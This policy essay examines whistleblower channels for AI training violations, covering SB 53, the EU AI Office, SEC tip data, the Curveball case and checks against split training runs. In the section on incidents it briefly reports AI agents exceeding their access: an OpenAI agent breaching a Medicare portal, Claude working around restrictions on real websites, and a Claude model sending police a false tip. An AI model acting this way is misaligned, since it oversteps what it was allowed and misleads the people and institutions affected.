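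The clearest allegation of lawbreaking that AI insiders have made is in a complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's former exit agreements. The complaint concerned employees' right to speak rather than a training run.

| Disclosure | Whom the insiders told first | Public evidence | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right to Warn" letter, 2024 | The public | None about a specific event | General warning |
| Microsoft's GPT-4 test, 2024 | Not clear | Kokotajlo's account, which Microsoft later partly confirmed | Broken company rule |
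| OpenAI's computing pledge, 2024 | Managers, who turned down requests for chips | Accounts from several people | Broken promise |
| Monitoring of OpenAI's tests, 2026 | Top executives | Emails that reporters saw | Unsafe practice |
| Coxon's posts and testimony, 2026 | The public, as far as is known | His own account | General warning, with some unsafe practice |
| OpenAI's internal security, 2026 | Top leaders and the board | Accounts from five people | Unsafe practice |
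| Unreleased models, 2026 | Probably colleagues and managers | Accounts from more than two dozen people | General warning and unsafe practice |

### Incidents that came out another way

Companies themselves disclosed some of the most serious incidents of 2026. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

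OpenAI's staff may not have known about the incident during the three months when none of them reported it. A review at OpenAI found earlier cases of unauthorized internet access that nobody had noticed at the time. Insiders can't report an incident that nobody at the company has seen, and unseen incidents will probably become more common as AI agents do more of the work.

Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. In one case from July, a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police, who called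 the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". These reports gave the public details it could hardly have got elsewhere, but the companies chose what to include and when to publish.

Outside groups have also found possible breaches of SB 53 by reading what companies publish. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards to keep the model from acting against the company's wishes. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

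The Midas Project did not need an insider to compare OpenAI's framework with the model's risk rating, because OpenAI had published both. Outsiders could not have made this comparison for a model the company had kept internal.

### No public case of a hidden run

Neither California nor the EU's AI Office has announced an insider report of a hidden training violation or published a count of the tips it has received. There may have been no violations, since few companies train models above the thresholds, the rules are recent, and SB 53's requirements are fairly easy to meet.

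But a year or so without a public case is weak evidence of compliance. Suppose five developers are each hiding a violation that 20 people know about, and each of those 100 people independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a year. The chance that nobody reports is 0.995^100, or about 61%. If someone started with a 50% chance that all five were hiding a violation and a 50% chance that none were, a year without reports would lower the chance that all five were hiding one only to about 38%.

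That calculation assumes every report becomes public, but officials usually keep reports confidential while they investigate. Ranbaxy pleaded guilty nearly eight years after Thakur's first email. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, so the Attorney General could already have a report about a falsified safety summary without the public knowing.

Staff may also stay silent, or go to a journalist, because they don't expect officials to help. In AIWI's survey of employees of frontier AI companies, 100% of respondents had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them, according to Ganz and Koch's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*.

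Ganz and Koch don't give the number of respondents or explain how AIWI chose them, which matters a lot for such a striking result. If ten randomly chosen employees had all given that answer, the share among all employees could still be as low as about 74%, at 95% confidence. With 50 employees, that lower bound would be about 94%. The respondents may also not be typical, because a charity that supports whistleblowers probably hears more from worried staff. Koch founded AIWI, which campaigns for stronger whistleblower protections.

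Confidence may have improved since the survey. Ganz and Koch note that California's Attorney General was hiring an AI expert, and the AI Office had just opened its reporting tool when they wrote. From January 2027, SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish anonymized information each year about reports from covered employees. This information may give the first official indication of whether insiders are using California's channel, though it need not cover reports from contractors or other staff.

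## How heavy is the burden of false, mistaken and strategic tips?

A regulator that invites AI insiders to report will receive some tips that are wrong, and it will have to spend time on them before it can identify them. Evidence from finance suggests that officials can cope with many bad tips if they treat each one as a reason to investigate, but it is dangerous for them to treat a tip as evidence in itself.

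### Lies, errors and convenient timing

Bad tips come in several kinds, and each needs a different remedy. The examples here are invented.

Suppose a manager at an AI company wants to delay a competitor's launch. He poses as one of the competitor's contractors and tells the AI Office that the competitor is training an undeclared model near Lyon. Satellite images show a large, busy data center there, which fits his story, and the competitor spends weeks answering questions about a training run that never happened.

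An honest engineer can cause the same trouble by mistake. She sees that 10,000 chips were booked for 20 days, multiplies by the chips' maximum speed of 10^15 operations a second, and gets about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold. But the chips reached only 40% of that speed, so the true total was about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which the company did not have to declare.

A strategic tip can be completely true. Suppose a tester learns in March that a manager deleted 30 failed trials from a safety summary. She reports it only in September, after the company refuses her a raise, to strengthen her position in the dispute. By then, the company has used the model for six months. Her tip would be only half true if she left out that she had helped delete the trials. Ship crews who collect photographs but wait until they reach an American port to report may also be timing their reports for gain.

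The threat of prosecution might stop the manager from lying, but it won't help the engineer, who believes what she says and needs someone to check her arithmetic, or the tester, who needs a reason to come forward in March.

A tipster's motive doesn't settle whether the tip is true. At least a third of the well-known whistleblowers in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* had a grudge, and their reports still succeeded. Competitors can be useful too. Arnold & Porter's *Top Takeaways From the Annual Report on the SEC’s Whistleblower Program* (2024) reports that 38% of the people the SEC rewarded in fiscal year 2024 were outsiders, a group that can include competitors as well as investors. Tips from people with suspicious motives are therefore worth checking carefully rather than discarding.

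### What 27,000 tips to the SEC show

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. The same two together sent over 14,000 the year before, or about 38 a day. The table combines the SEC's 2025 figures with Arnold & Porter's for earlier years.

| Fiscal year | All tips | From the two people | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,911 | Not reported | 6,911 |
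| 2021 | 12,210 | Not reported | 12,210 |
| 2022 | 12,322 | Not reported | 12,322 |
| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | About 11,400 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | Over 14,000 | About 11,000 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 |

Without the two heavy filers, the apparent boom of 2023 and 2024 becomes a slight decline. Arnold & Porter says they "figured out a way to spam" the SEC's system and that they also distort the figures on the subjects of tips. Market manipulation was the most common subject in 2024, at 37% of tips, but that may largely reflect the category these two people chose on the form.

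The SEC also barred five people from its program in 2025. The bar applies to people who make three or more frivolous claims for a reward, so the figure doesn't show how many people lied in their tips. When a case ends in more than $1 million of sanctions, the SEC posts a notice, and anybody can claim that their tip led to the case. Some people who claim have no plausible connection to it. In 2024, the SEC barred one person, and Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* could not determine whether that person was one of the heavy filers.

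Dividing the 48 people who received rewards in 2025 by the 27,000 tips gives about one in 560, but that ratio doesn't measure the share of tips that are good. Most of those people had sent their tips in earlier years, since the SEC has to finish a case before it pays anyone. Several people can also share a reward for exposing the same fraud, so the number of people rewarded isn't a count of good tips.

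Many true tips never earn a reward either. The sanctions may come to less than $1 million, or the SEC may already know about the fraud. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* describes a man who told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme but went to the SEC only when its investigation was well under way. An appeals court ruled in September 2026 that he was not entitled to a reward, though his information may have been accurate.

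The SEC's capacity also limits the number of rewards. The SEC (2026) filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2026, and 113 of those were follow-on proceedings, which seek to restrict people after an earlier conviction or court order. One action can draw on many tips, but most of the 27,000 tips could not have led to a case even if all of them had been true.

The number of rewards also varies for reasons that have little to do with the quality of tips. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC refused all 24 claims in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. Smoak's (2026) *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* reports that by the end of the year the SEC had made 65 awards worth more than $158 million, over twice the 2025 total. A real hit rate would be the share of investigated tips that turned out to be true,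 and the SEC's 2025 report doesn't include that figure.

### Do rewards attract worse tips?

The best evidence comes from lawsuits, and it is fairly reassuring. Dey and colleagues linked larger rewards to more qui tam suits, and the extra suits seem to have been no weaker than the rest. Dyck and colleagues found no excess of frivolous shareholder suits in healthcare, where employees can often win rewards.

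Most qui tam suits end without a settlement, but this can happen even when the claims are true, because the whistleblower lacks proof or the government doesn't want to pursue the case. Comparing dismissal rates for similar suits with and without a reward would be more useful, and the healthcare comparison does this only roughly.

Qui tam suits also have a filter that most tips lack. The whistleblower normally has to persuade a lawyer to spend years on the case, often for a share of the winnings, and a sensible lawyer won't take a hopeless case. A tip can be submitted through a website in a few minutes, without anyone screening it first. The evidence from lawsuits therefore can't show that rewarding simple tips would leave their quality unchanged. Givati's model supports larger rewards when whistleblowers have a lot to lose, but larger rewards would also make a successful lie more profitable.

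Rewards directly create work for officials, who have to decide who gets the money. In 2025, the SEC turned down nearly six people for each one it paid. Every refusal took staff time. The refusals are not a count of bad tips, though, because some of the people turned down may have sent accurate information that investigators didn't use.

### Ten true tips in a thousand

If true tips are rare, even a good screening process will pass more false tips than true ones. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 tips, of which ten are true. Its staff screen each tip by reading it and making a few calls, and they pass 90% of the true tips and 5% of the false ones. That is nine true tips and about 50 false ones (5% of 990), so only about 15% of the tips that pass are true.

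The screen still saves a great deal of work. If a full investigation takes two officials a month, investigating all 1,000 tips would take 167 officials a year, while investigating the 59 that passed would take about ten. The screen misses one true tip, and about 85% of the tips that pass it are false.

The table shows what happens if one thing changes.

| Change | True tips passed | False tips passed | Share true |
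|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| The screen catches every true tip | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| The screen wrongly passes 2.5% instead of 5% | 9 | 25 | 27% |
| 50 of the 1,000 tips are true | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| Staff add an equally good, independent check | 8 | 2 or 3 | 77% |

The independent check helps most, but it has to use different evidence. If one official judges whether the engineer's story is plausible and another compares her figures with the cloud company's bill, they are unlikely to make the same mistake. A second official who only rereads the story will probably believe it for the same reasons as the first.

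An AI regulator might receive far fewer tips than the SEC, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and their staff number in the thousands. But many people with no inside knowledge have strong feelings about AI, and some of them will send tips. The two heavy filers show that even a few people can create a large burden.

### Why fining innocent companies weakens the law

A regulator that fines companies on weak evidence, hoping to deter violations, can end up encouraging them. A company decides whether to obey the law by comparing what happens if it does with what happens if it doesn't, and when the evidence is weak, it may be fined even if it obeys.

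Let G be what a company gains from a violation and F the fine. Let g be the chance of a fine if the company is guilty and i the chance if it is innocent. On average, breaking the law is worth G − gF, and obeying it is worth −iF. A company that cares only about money will obey if (g − i)F is larger than G, so deterrence depends on the gap between the two chances, not on g alone.

In the earlier example, a company would gain $50 million from a hidden run and could face a $300 million fine. If the regulator fines 25% of guilty companies and 1% of innocent ones, breaking the law raises the company's chance of being fined by 24 percentage points. That adds $72 million to its expected fines, which is enough to deter it. If the regulator starts to accept unsupported tips, it might fine 35% of the guilty but also 20% of the innocent. Breaking the law would then raise the chance of a fine by only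 15 points, adding $45 million to expected fines, and the violation would become profitable even though guilty companies are more likely to be fined than before.

Companies that fear false accusations may also let fewer employees see compute totals and test results. That would leave fewer witnesses to a real violation.

Very large penalties can also weaken reports as evidence when nobody can verify them. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a powerful person who might abuse several others, each of whom can report it. If the punishment is very large compared with the gain from abuse, an abuser who has already harmed one person has more reason to leave the rest alone. A victim therefore has grounds to think she is the only one, but she would rather report if others will too. As a result, reports in the model can become almost worthless as evidence and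 abuse can become common. One remedy in the model is a smaller punishment.

This complicates the idea of raising penalties to fund larger rewards, but it probably applies less to hidden training runs. The engineers on a run all see the same violation, so one who notices it has reason to think others have too. The regulator can also check their reports against records.

### Why officials should sometimes investigate without a tip

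Acting on true tips can also do harm, because an investigation can expose the person who reported. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) studies a game with an authority, a possible offender, and a monitor who sees what the offender does. The offender can threaten to punish the monitor if the authority steps in. If the authority steps in only after a report, the offender can tell that the monitor reported. A monitor who believes the threat therefore keeps quiet, so an authority that follows reports too closely stops receiving them.

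Their solution is to make investigations depend less on reports. Suppose a company tells its only outside tester that it will cancel her contract if the regulator ever investigates. If the regulator investigates after every report and never otherwise, staying silent guarantees that she keeps her contract. But if it also investigates 30% of the companies that nobody has reported, she could lose the contract even if she says nothing. If it also does not investigate 20% of reports, reporting raises her risk from 30% to 80%, instead of from zero to 100%, which makes the threat half as strong.

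It also becomes harder for the company to know whether a tester reported it. If 10% of companies have a tester who reports, the regulator investigates 8% of all companies after a report and another 27% at random. A company under investigation would then have only about a 23% chance of having been reported.

Ignoring a true report to protect the person who made it is hard to justify if the danger is serious, and even a delay could outlast a 96-day training run. A better way to get most of that protection is to run extra investigations without a tip. With five frontier developers, investigating 30% of them each year would mean one or two investigations a year. These would also make lies less harmful, because an investigation would no longer suggest that somebody had accused the company.

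Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model also gives a reason not to judge a program by how many tips it receives. A drop in reports might mean that companies are behaving better or that they are intimidating their staff more effectively. The paper shows that an authority can still learn from reports it can't verify if it designs its policy with this ambiguity in mind. Results from random investigations would help, since finding violations that way doesn't depend on anyone being willing to report them.

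### Curveball

One of the most damaging false tips of recent decades came from a real insider, who described a secret weapons program that didn't exist. In 2000, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had fled to Germany, told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in trucks. Intelligence officials code-named him Curveball.

His stories reached the United States through an arm of the Defense Department that saw itself as a mere "conduit" and did not try to check him. The WMD Commission, an official American inquiry that reported in 2005, found that he supplied about 100 detailed reports on mobile weapons facilities. Two other sources supplied one each. An official US intelligence assessment in October 2002 cited multiple sources for its judgment, so readers could not see how much it depended on one man.

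There were plenty of warnings about the source. In 2001, two foreign intelligence services pointed out that images of one site showed a wall across the path the trucks supposedly used. Analysts set this aside, suggesting that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them. In April 2002, a foreign service told the CIA that some of the source's behavior was typical of people it would normally judge to be fabricators, though it still thought much of his reporting was true. Later that year, a representative of the service handling him privately told a CIA official that the source might be making things up, and that the service would deny having said so.

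At a heated CIA meeting that December, an analyst defended the informant's reports as detailed, technically accurate and confirmed by another source. A colleague replied that the other source confirmed only that the informant had been to the site, not that he knew of any weapons work there. She had also noticed that he became less helpful once he had the right to stay in Germany. The analyst seems to have won the argument.

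On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations that Iraq had biological weapons and the means to make them. The National Security Archive notes that the CIA material behind this claim relied mainly on Curveball. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, an officer said he warned the CIA's director, George Tenet, around midnight before the speech. The officer said Tenet replied "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet did not recall the warning.

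In 2011, Janabi admitted to the *Guardian* that he had invented the trucks to help bring down Saddam Hussein (republished in Common Dreams, 2011). He said he had backed down after German officials visited his former boss in mid-2000 and the boss denied that there were any trucks. He also said the officials had hinted that his pregnant wife might not be allowed to join him if he didn't cooperate. His account of the officials' behavior needs some caution because he is an admitted liar.

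The analysts mostly kept checking whether the story made technical sense. A chemical engineer can easily pass that test, and an AI engineer could invent an equally convincing training run. The analysts also treated missing evidence as a sign of good hiding. A CIA memorandum argued that years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors "indicate they are well hidden". An official looking for a secret training run could easily make the same mistake, because a real one would also leave few traces outside the company. Officials could reduce this risk by writing down in advance which bookings, job logs and bills should exist if the tip is true, and becoming more doubtful if they don't.

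Curveball is one extreme case and doesn't show that people who report hidden programs usually lie. Vladimir Pasechnik, for example, told the truth about the Soviet program. AI regulators should also find it easier to check tips than the CIA did, since they can demand records from a company in their own jurisdiction.

### Filters and what they cost honest people

Requiring a sworn statement, as the chip-smuggling bill before Congress would, makes lying riskier but does little to prevent honest mistakes. It may also deter an engineer who is 80% sure of her FLOP total. The form should therefore ask her to swear that she believes her account and has explained how she knows it, not that the company broke the law. An anonymous tipster cannot make a meaningful sworn statement unless someone else keeps a record of her name.

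*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office* recommends letting people report anonymously through a lawyer or an online platform. A lawyer knows who the client is, can pass on officials' questions, and may spot a weak claim before it reaches them. But lawyers are expensive, and since California offers no reward, few would work for a share of one. Requiring a lawyer would therefore exclude a contractor with little money more often than a rival company with a legal department. The paper also suggests offering advice to people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause. That could catch many honest errors early, and it is free for the reporter.

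Barring repeat abusers is easy and seems fair, but anonymous tipsters can evade a bar by using another name. It could also silence persistent people who are right, such as Frederic Whitehurst at the FBI. Officials should therefore bar someone only after finding several of that person's tips frivolous, and should not count tips they never investigated or couldn't prove.

Lying to American federal officials is already a crime. Penalties for lying are aimed at the right people, but they may also deter an honest employee who doesn't trust a prosecutor to tell a lie from a mistake, and her employer's lawyers may encourage that fear. Punishing only statements that officials can prove were knowingly false would protect her, but many liars would also go unpunished.

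Documents that officials can check are the best way to screen tips because they work whatever the tipster's motive. A job number and a date would let an official find the miscounted run and recalculate its total, or discover that the rival's run never existed. The tester's pay dispute would be nearly irrelevant, because officials could check the original test results for the 30 failures. Collecting documents can put honest tipsters at risk, since downloading a file can leave a record that identifies them. They could instead tell officials where the file is and let them demand it. Documents also should not be required, because an executive may have given the order aloud.

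AI makes such checks more important. A chatbot can write a tip in seconds with the kind of technical detail that impressed Curveball's defenders, and it can help forge a screenshot to go with it. An AI agent can also submit a tip itself, as a Claude model did when it sent a false one to the Philadelphia police. It is unknown whether AI has raised the number of tips. Excluding the two heavy filers, tips to the SEC rose by roughly a third in 2025, but the SEC gave no reason, and market conditions or publicity could also explain the increase.

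Rejecting tips because they look AI-written would be a mistake. A chatbot might have helped Dinesh Thakur write a first email about Ranbaxy that regulators would have answered. An engineer has good reason to use one if she is writing in a second language or disguising a style her manager would recognize. Officials can ignore the writing style and ask which company record would confirm the claim.

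## What would a reporting channel for training violations need?

Officials need technical knowledge to ask for the right company record and legal powers to get it. Suppose Inès, an infrastructure engineer in Lyon, contacts the EU's AI Office. Her company has told the office, in reply to a routine request, that it trained four separate models one after another, each for 12 days on the same 10,000 chips. Each took a little over 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold of 10^25. Inès says the runs trained a single model, with each run after the first continuing from the previous run's weights. If she is right, the model took about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company should have notified the European Commission.

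A known weakness of compute thresholds is that a developer can split a training run to stay under them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a violator could divide one large training job among several small data centers that each look harmless. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check that reported compute is accurate or that nobody has split a run to stay under a threshold.

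### Receiving and judging the tip

Inès can write anonymously through the AI Office's online tool and, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, attach documents. The tool's secure inbox for follow-up questions is probably its most useful part, because a first message rarely contains everything an investigator needs. Dinesh Thakur's first email about Ranbaxy got no reply, perhaps because it lacked detail. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) lists shareholders and members of management bodies among the intended users. A director may know things about the company's plans that Inès doesn't.

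Someone who understands training then has to read her message. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that providers must count all the computing that directly contributes to updating a model's parameters, including pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. So it matters whether the later runs built on the earlier ones, and Inès could be wrong about that. The company may have trained the model four times, each time from random weights, and kept the best version. It would have used the same chips for the same 48 days, but no single model would have passed the threshold.

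The official should ask her which file the second job loaded when it started, though an official who has never trained a model might not think to ask. The tip is strong if she saw the job load the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from the first run, but weak if she only noticed that the four jobs had similar names.

### Preserving the records

The company could destroy most of the evidence by deleting a few checkpoints and logs. It might even do so innocently, since old checkpoints take up a lot of storage. The office therefore has to make sure the company keeps its records before revealing what it suspects. If the office asked about four specific jobs, managers could look up who had opened those records. It would be safer to ask every large developer to keep a year's worth of checkpoints and logs.

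WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) notes that providers must document how they estimated their compute, so some records should already exist. Those records would not expose this violation, because each of the four estimates is correct. Scher mentions a stronger option, a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's code, which would let an auditor detect later changes. A similar ledger of checkpoints would show which earlier run, if any, each run started from.

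### Comparing chips and power with the filing

Each run used 10,000 chips for 288 hours, or 2.88 million chip-hours, so the four together used about 11.5 million. The office can compare this total with the cloud company's bill or, if the developer owns its chips, with readings from meters on the units that supply power to the servers. Baker and colleagues note that chip-hours are the industry's usual billing unit and are fairly easy to measure. If the records showed 14.4 million, the company would have to explain the extra 2.88 million, which would match a fifth run.

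In this case the totals match because the company reported the size of each run accurately and lied only about whether the runs were separate. Counting chip-hours therefore can't prove the violation.

Counting can also produce a false alarm. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors assume a high efficiency, so that developers can't hide compute by running their chips more efficiently than expected. They say developers commonly reach around 50% of the chips' maximum speed in training. At 50%, 11.5 million chip-hours would produce about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but the company's four runs add up to only 1.7 × 10^25. The gap is the size of one more run, so an official might accuse the company of hiding a fifth run when the chips had actually run at 40%.

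Power readings can show what kind of work the chips were doing. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a detection method on simulated data. It detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator didn't try to hide them, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, so an electricity bill would not be enough, and the office could not recover the readings later if nobody had installed a meter. For Inès's tip, the readings would confirm only that the company was training something, which it admits.

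The training logs are much better evidence. A model that starts from random weights makes poor predictions at first, so its error begins high and falls quickly. If the error in the second run begins roughly where the first run's ended, the second probably continued the first. The office could then load the first run's last checkpoint, repeat a few steps of the second run, and see whether it gets the same results. This kind of proof would not depend on Inès's honesty or motives.

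### Interviews and the decision

The deadline for notifying the Commission depends on when the company knew it would cross the threshold, which the logs would not show. The running total passed 10^25 on about day 29, during the third run. If the directors approved a 48-day plan at the start, the two-week deadline passed on day 14. If they decided on each run only after seeing the results of the last, they may not have known until they approved the third.

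Emails and budget requests might settle this. Otherwise, investigators would have to interview the engineers, finance staff and lawyers separately and ask them the same narrow questions. They should also interview plenty of people who know nothing, so that Inès doesn't stand out. Baker and colleagues note that coworkers can agree on a lie but may struggle to tell it convincingly. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because of the potential for abuse.

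EU law may not give the AI Office the power to hold these interviews. The *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025) do not include interviews in their list of the office's powers, although the Commission promised more detailed rules. Without this power, the office may have to rely on volunteers or send written questions, which the company's lawyers would answer.

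If the logs show that the runs trained one continuous model, the office can fine the company. If each run started from scratch, the office should close the case and tell Inès why. The case is hardest if the checkpoints are gone and the office has only an engineer's word against the company's. A fine on that evidence could punish an innocent company, but the office could tell the company to keep its checkpoints in future and then examine its next large run.

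### Who could do this now?

The AI Office comes closest to meeting the requirements in this case. The table compares it with four other bodies that could handle part of the work.

| Body | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | An anonymous channel, and powers to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines | A clearly stated power to interview staff |
| California's Attorney General | The power to sue under SB 53 | Any declaration of individual runs to compare with a tip |
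| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and risk summaries from companies | A clear power to make a company change its behavior |
| UK AI Security Institute | Experts who test advanced models | A legal right to test them, since developers have to agree |
| SEC | A large tip program, rewards, and the power to compel testimony | Authority over training, unless the company misled investors |

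In California, Inès's company would have had no notification rule to break.

### Telling staff enough to recognize a violation

Inès happened to know what her company had told the AI Office, but most engineers wouldn't. Baker and colleagues suggest a fairly simple way to show them. The company puts its declarations, such as its training code and how it divided its chips between projects, on an ordinary computer. An engineer then reads the parts about her own work. A representative of the company and one of the regulator supervise her, but neither can see the screen or keyboard. This assures the company that she isn't copying its secrets, and the regulator that she has had a chance to read the declarations. The regulator also checks that she saw the version it received by taking a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them.

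An engineer who had worked on the second run would see the words "separate model" and know they were false. If 200 engineers each spent half an hour on the process, it would take 100 hours in total, which is not much for a run that costs tens of millions of dollars. The process would achieve little if the company had chosen a small, loyal team.

Baker and colleagues also want to limit what whistleblowers hand over. Whistleblowers could describe a violation in general terms and say where officials should look, but they could not transfer models, data or code except through technology that keeps them confidential. This limit would hardly hinder Inès, because a job number and a date are enough to start an investigation.

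The company and the regulator could also agree in advance on which questions officials may ask. Staff could then tell the company if officials pressed them for trade secrets. But if staff can repeat the questions to their managers, an unusually specific question will reveal what the regulator suspects. Officials could reduce this risk by asking everyone the same standard questions, including whether each run started from scratch.

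### Two sets of recommendations

Two 2026 publications give detailed advice on AI whistleblowing. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, by Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker, recommends how to run a dedicated office. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide published by AIWI, focuses on what legislators should write into law.

| Issue | Beri and Baker | Ganz and Koch | Evidence |
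|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 10–30% of the penalty, or more | Not recommended | Larger rewards brought modestly more lawsuits |
| Retaliation | Ban it, and offer witness protection after threats | Ban it, cover lost shares and visas, and punish managers | Good evidence that fear discourages reports |
| Anonymity | Through a lawyer or a website | Inside the company and with officials | Some evidence that it encourages reports |
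| Officials' capacity | Enough staff and money to process tips | Technical AI expertise | Past overload, but no direct test |
| Replies | No deadlines | Acknowledge in a set time, such as 7 days, and give feedback, for example in 3 months | No direct test |
| Advice | An official body to help people judge whether they have reasonable cause | Not included | No direct test |
| Awareness | Publicity, training and endorsements | A workplace notice or yearly letter about staff rights | Other programs started slowly, possibly because few people knew of them |

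They agree on protection, anonymity and the need for capable officials. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC had only 30 to 50 people sorting its tips. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in 2024, which would be 500 to 830 per person at that staffing level, although two filers sent more than half of them. An AI office would probably receive fewer tips, but each could take much longer to judge. Judging Inès's tip would require somebody who can read a training log. Ganz and Koch recognize the need for such expertise, but Beri and Baker don't mention it in their advice on staffing.

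Their biggest disagreement is over rewards. Leaving rewards out makes little difference in California while a share of the maximum penalty would be so small. It could be a serious omission in the EU, where fines can be hundreds of times larger.

Neither publication offers strong evidence for its more specific advice. Beri and Baker draw on 30 famous, successful cases, while Ganz and Koch rely mostly on existing standards for whistleblower laws. Ganz and Koch claim that protections "surface 40% of fraud" in other industries. That is close to the ACFE's figure for tips, which is a poor guide to violations by the employer itself. Ganz and Koch also say the main deterrent to reporting is the belief that nothing will happen, but fear of retaliation and social pressure were about as common in Beri and Baker's sample.

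Ganz and Koch point out an important problem that Beri and Baker miss. Raising concerns is a normal part of a safety tester's job, so an employer may argue that the law doesn't protect a tester who does it. Ganz and Koch would protect these reports explicitly. They also want a company's internal channel to be independent of its executives and lawyers, ideally under the board's control. Such a channel would help if a manager had disguised the Lyon run, but not if the directors had ordered it.

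### Asking people instead of waiting for them

An office could get information from insiders who would never volunteer it, for example by making named staff sign the company's filings. Scher's model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which makes chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their company's financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. For an AI filing, the people who ran the training could sign along with the executives.

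The wording of a signed statement would matter a great deal. Inès's managers could sign a statement that "the company complies with the AI Act" and later blame the lawyers. They would find it much harder to explain having signed "no model listed here started from the weights of another". Scher considers signed statements cheap but ineffective against a highly competent violator, who would pick loyal people to sign. They should work better at a mostly law-abiding company where one manager is cutting corners.

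Routine confidential interviews could detect more violations than waiting for staff to come forward. Suppose ten of a company's 200 technical staff know about a violation, and officials interview 40 of the 200 at random. There is about a 90% chance that they will speak to at least one of the ten. If each of the ten would tell the truth with a probability of one in five, the chance of learning about the violation is about a third. If each instead had a 0.5% chance of volunteering a report in a year, the chance of at least one report would be only 5%. The one-in-five figure is a guess, and colleagues may all agree to lie. But answering a question takes less courage than volunteering a report, and if everyone is interviewed, being seen with an official doesn't mark anyone as an informant. The international treaty banning chemical weapons already gives inspectors the right to interview staff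 at the sites they visit.

A legislature could also require staff to report violations they know about. Scher describes a precedent from 1973, when CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter. A duty like this would let Inès tell her colleagues that she had no choice, an excuse they might accept.

The duty could also backfire. If Inès waited three months before she wrote to the AI Office, her tip would reveal that she had broken the law herself. The longer she waited, the more reason she would have to stay silent. Employees might also report every trivial doubt to protect themselves. A safer duty would cover only the few people who run training and safety testing, and would exempt anyone who reports late but before an investigation begins. It would also need the protection for reports made as part of a job, or an employer could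 argue that the law doesn't cover a report the employee was required to make.

### Distrust, leaks and smaller teams

AI companies could reasonably object that these measures would make colleagues suspicious of each other. Researchers who expect a routine interview may stop writing down their doubts or discussing failed tests openly, and safety work depends on both. Narrow questions about compute totals and filings should do less damage than an invitation to report anything worrying, and a duty to report colleagues would probably do the most.

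Leaks are a more serious problem. A regulator that knows how five companies train their models would be an obvious target for spies, and a single stolen idea could be worth far more than the fine at stake. This risk is a good reason to keep checkpoints and code on the company's premises and have officials examine them there. It is a weaker reason to avoid interviews, because an official can ask whether two runs were connected without knowing how the model works.

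Companies could also respond by telling fewer people about a training run, which would make a voluntary report much less likely. Signed filings can partly counteract this, because a company that needs signatures from five people in different divisions has to tell each of them something about the run. Regulators could also require that a minimum number of staff have access to compute records. But each extra person with access is another possible target for a spy, so the required access should cover totals and dates but not the methods that rivals most want.

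### When a government is the violator

Inès can report to a government agency. Under an international agreement, however, the secret training run might belong to her own government, which could read her messages, block them or imprison her. Baker and colleagues explain that ordinary encryption can't protect someone whose computer contains spyware or who works in view of a camera. They therefore propose that the inspecting side secure a building near the workplace, and that the host country regularly send relevant employees there for private interviews. Every visit would last the same time, so that a longer conversation wouldn't reveal who had reported something.

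The host government could leave out the people who know most, or send impostors. Inspectors could check names against published research and test whether visitors know what their claimed jobs require. Any of the impostors could also reveal the deception. Sending everyone would be impractical at a chipmaker like TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees, so inspectors would still have to choose among them.

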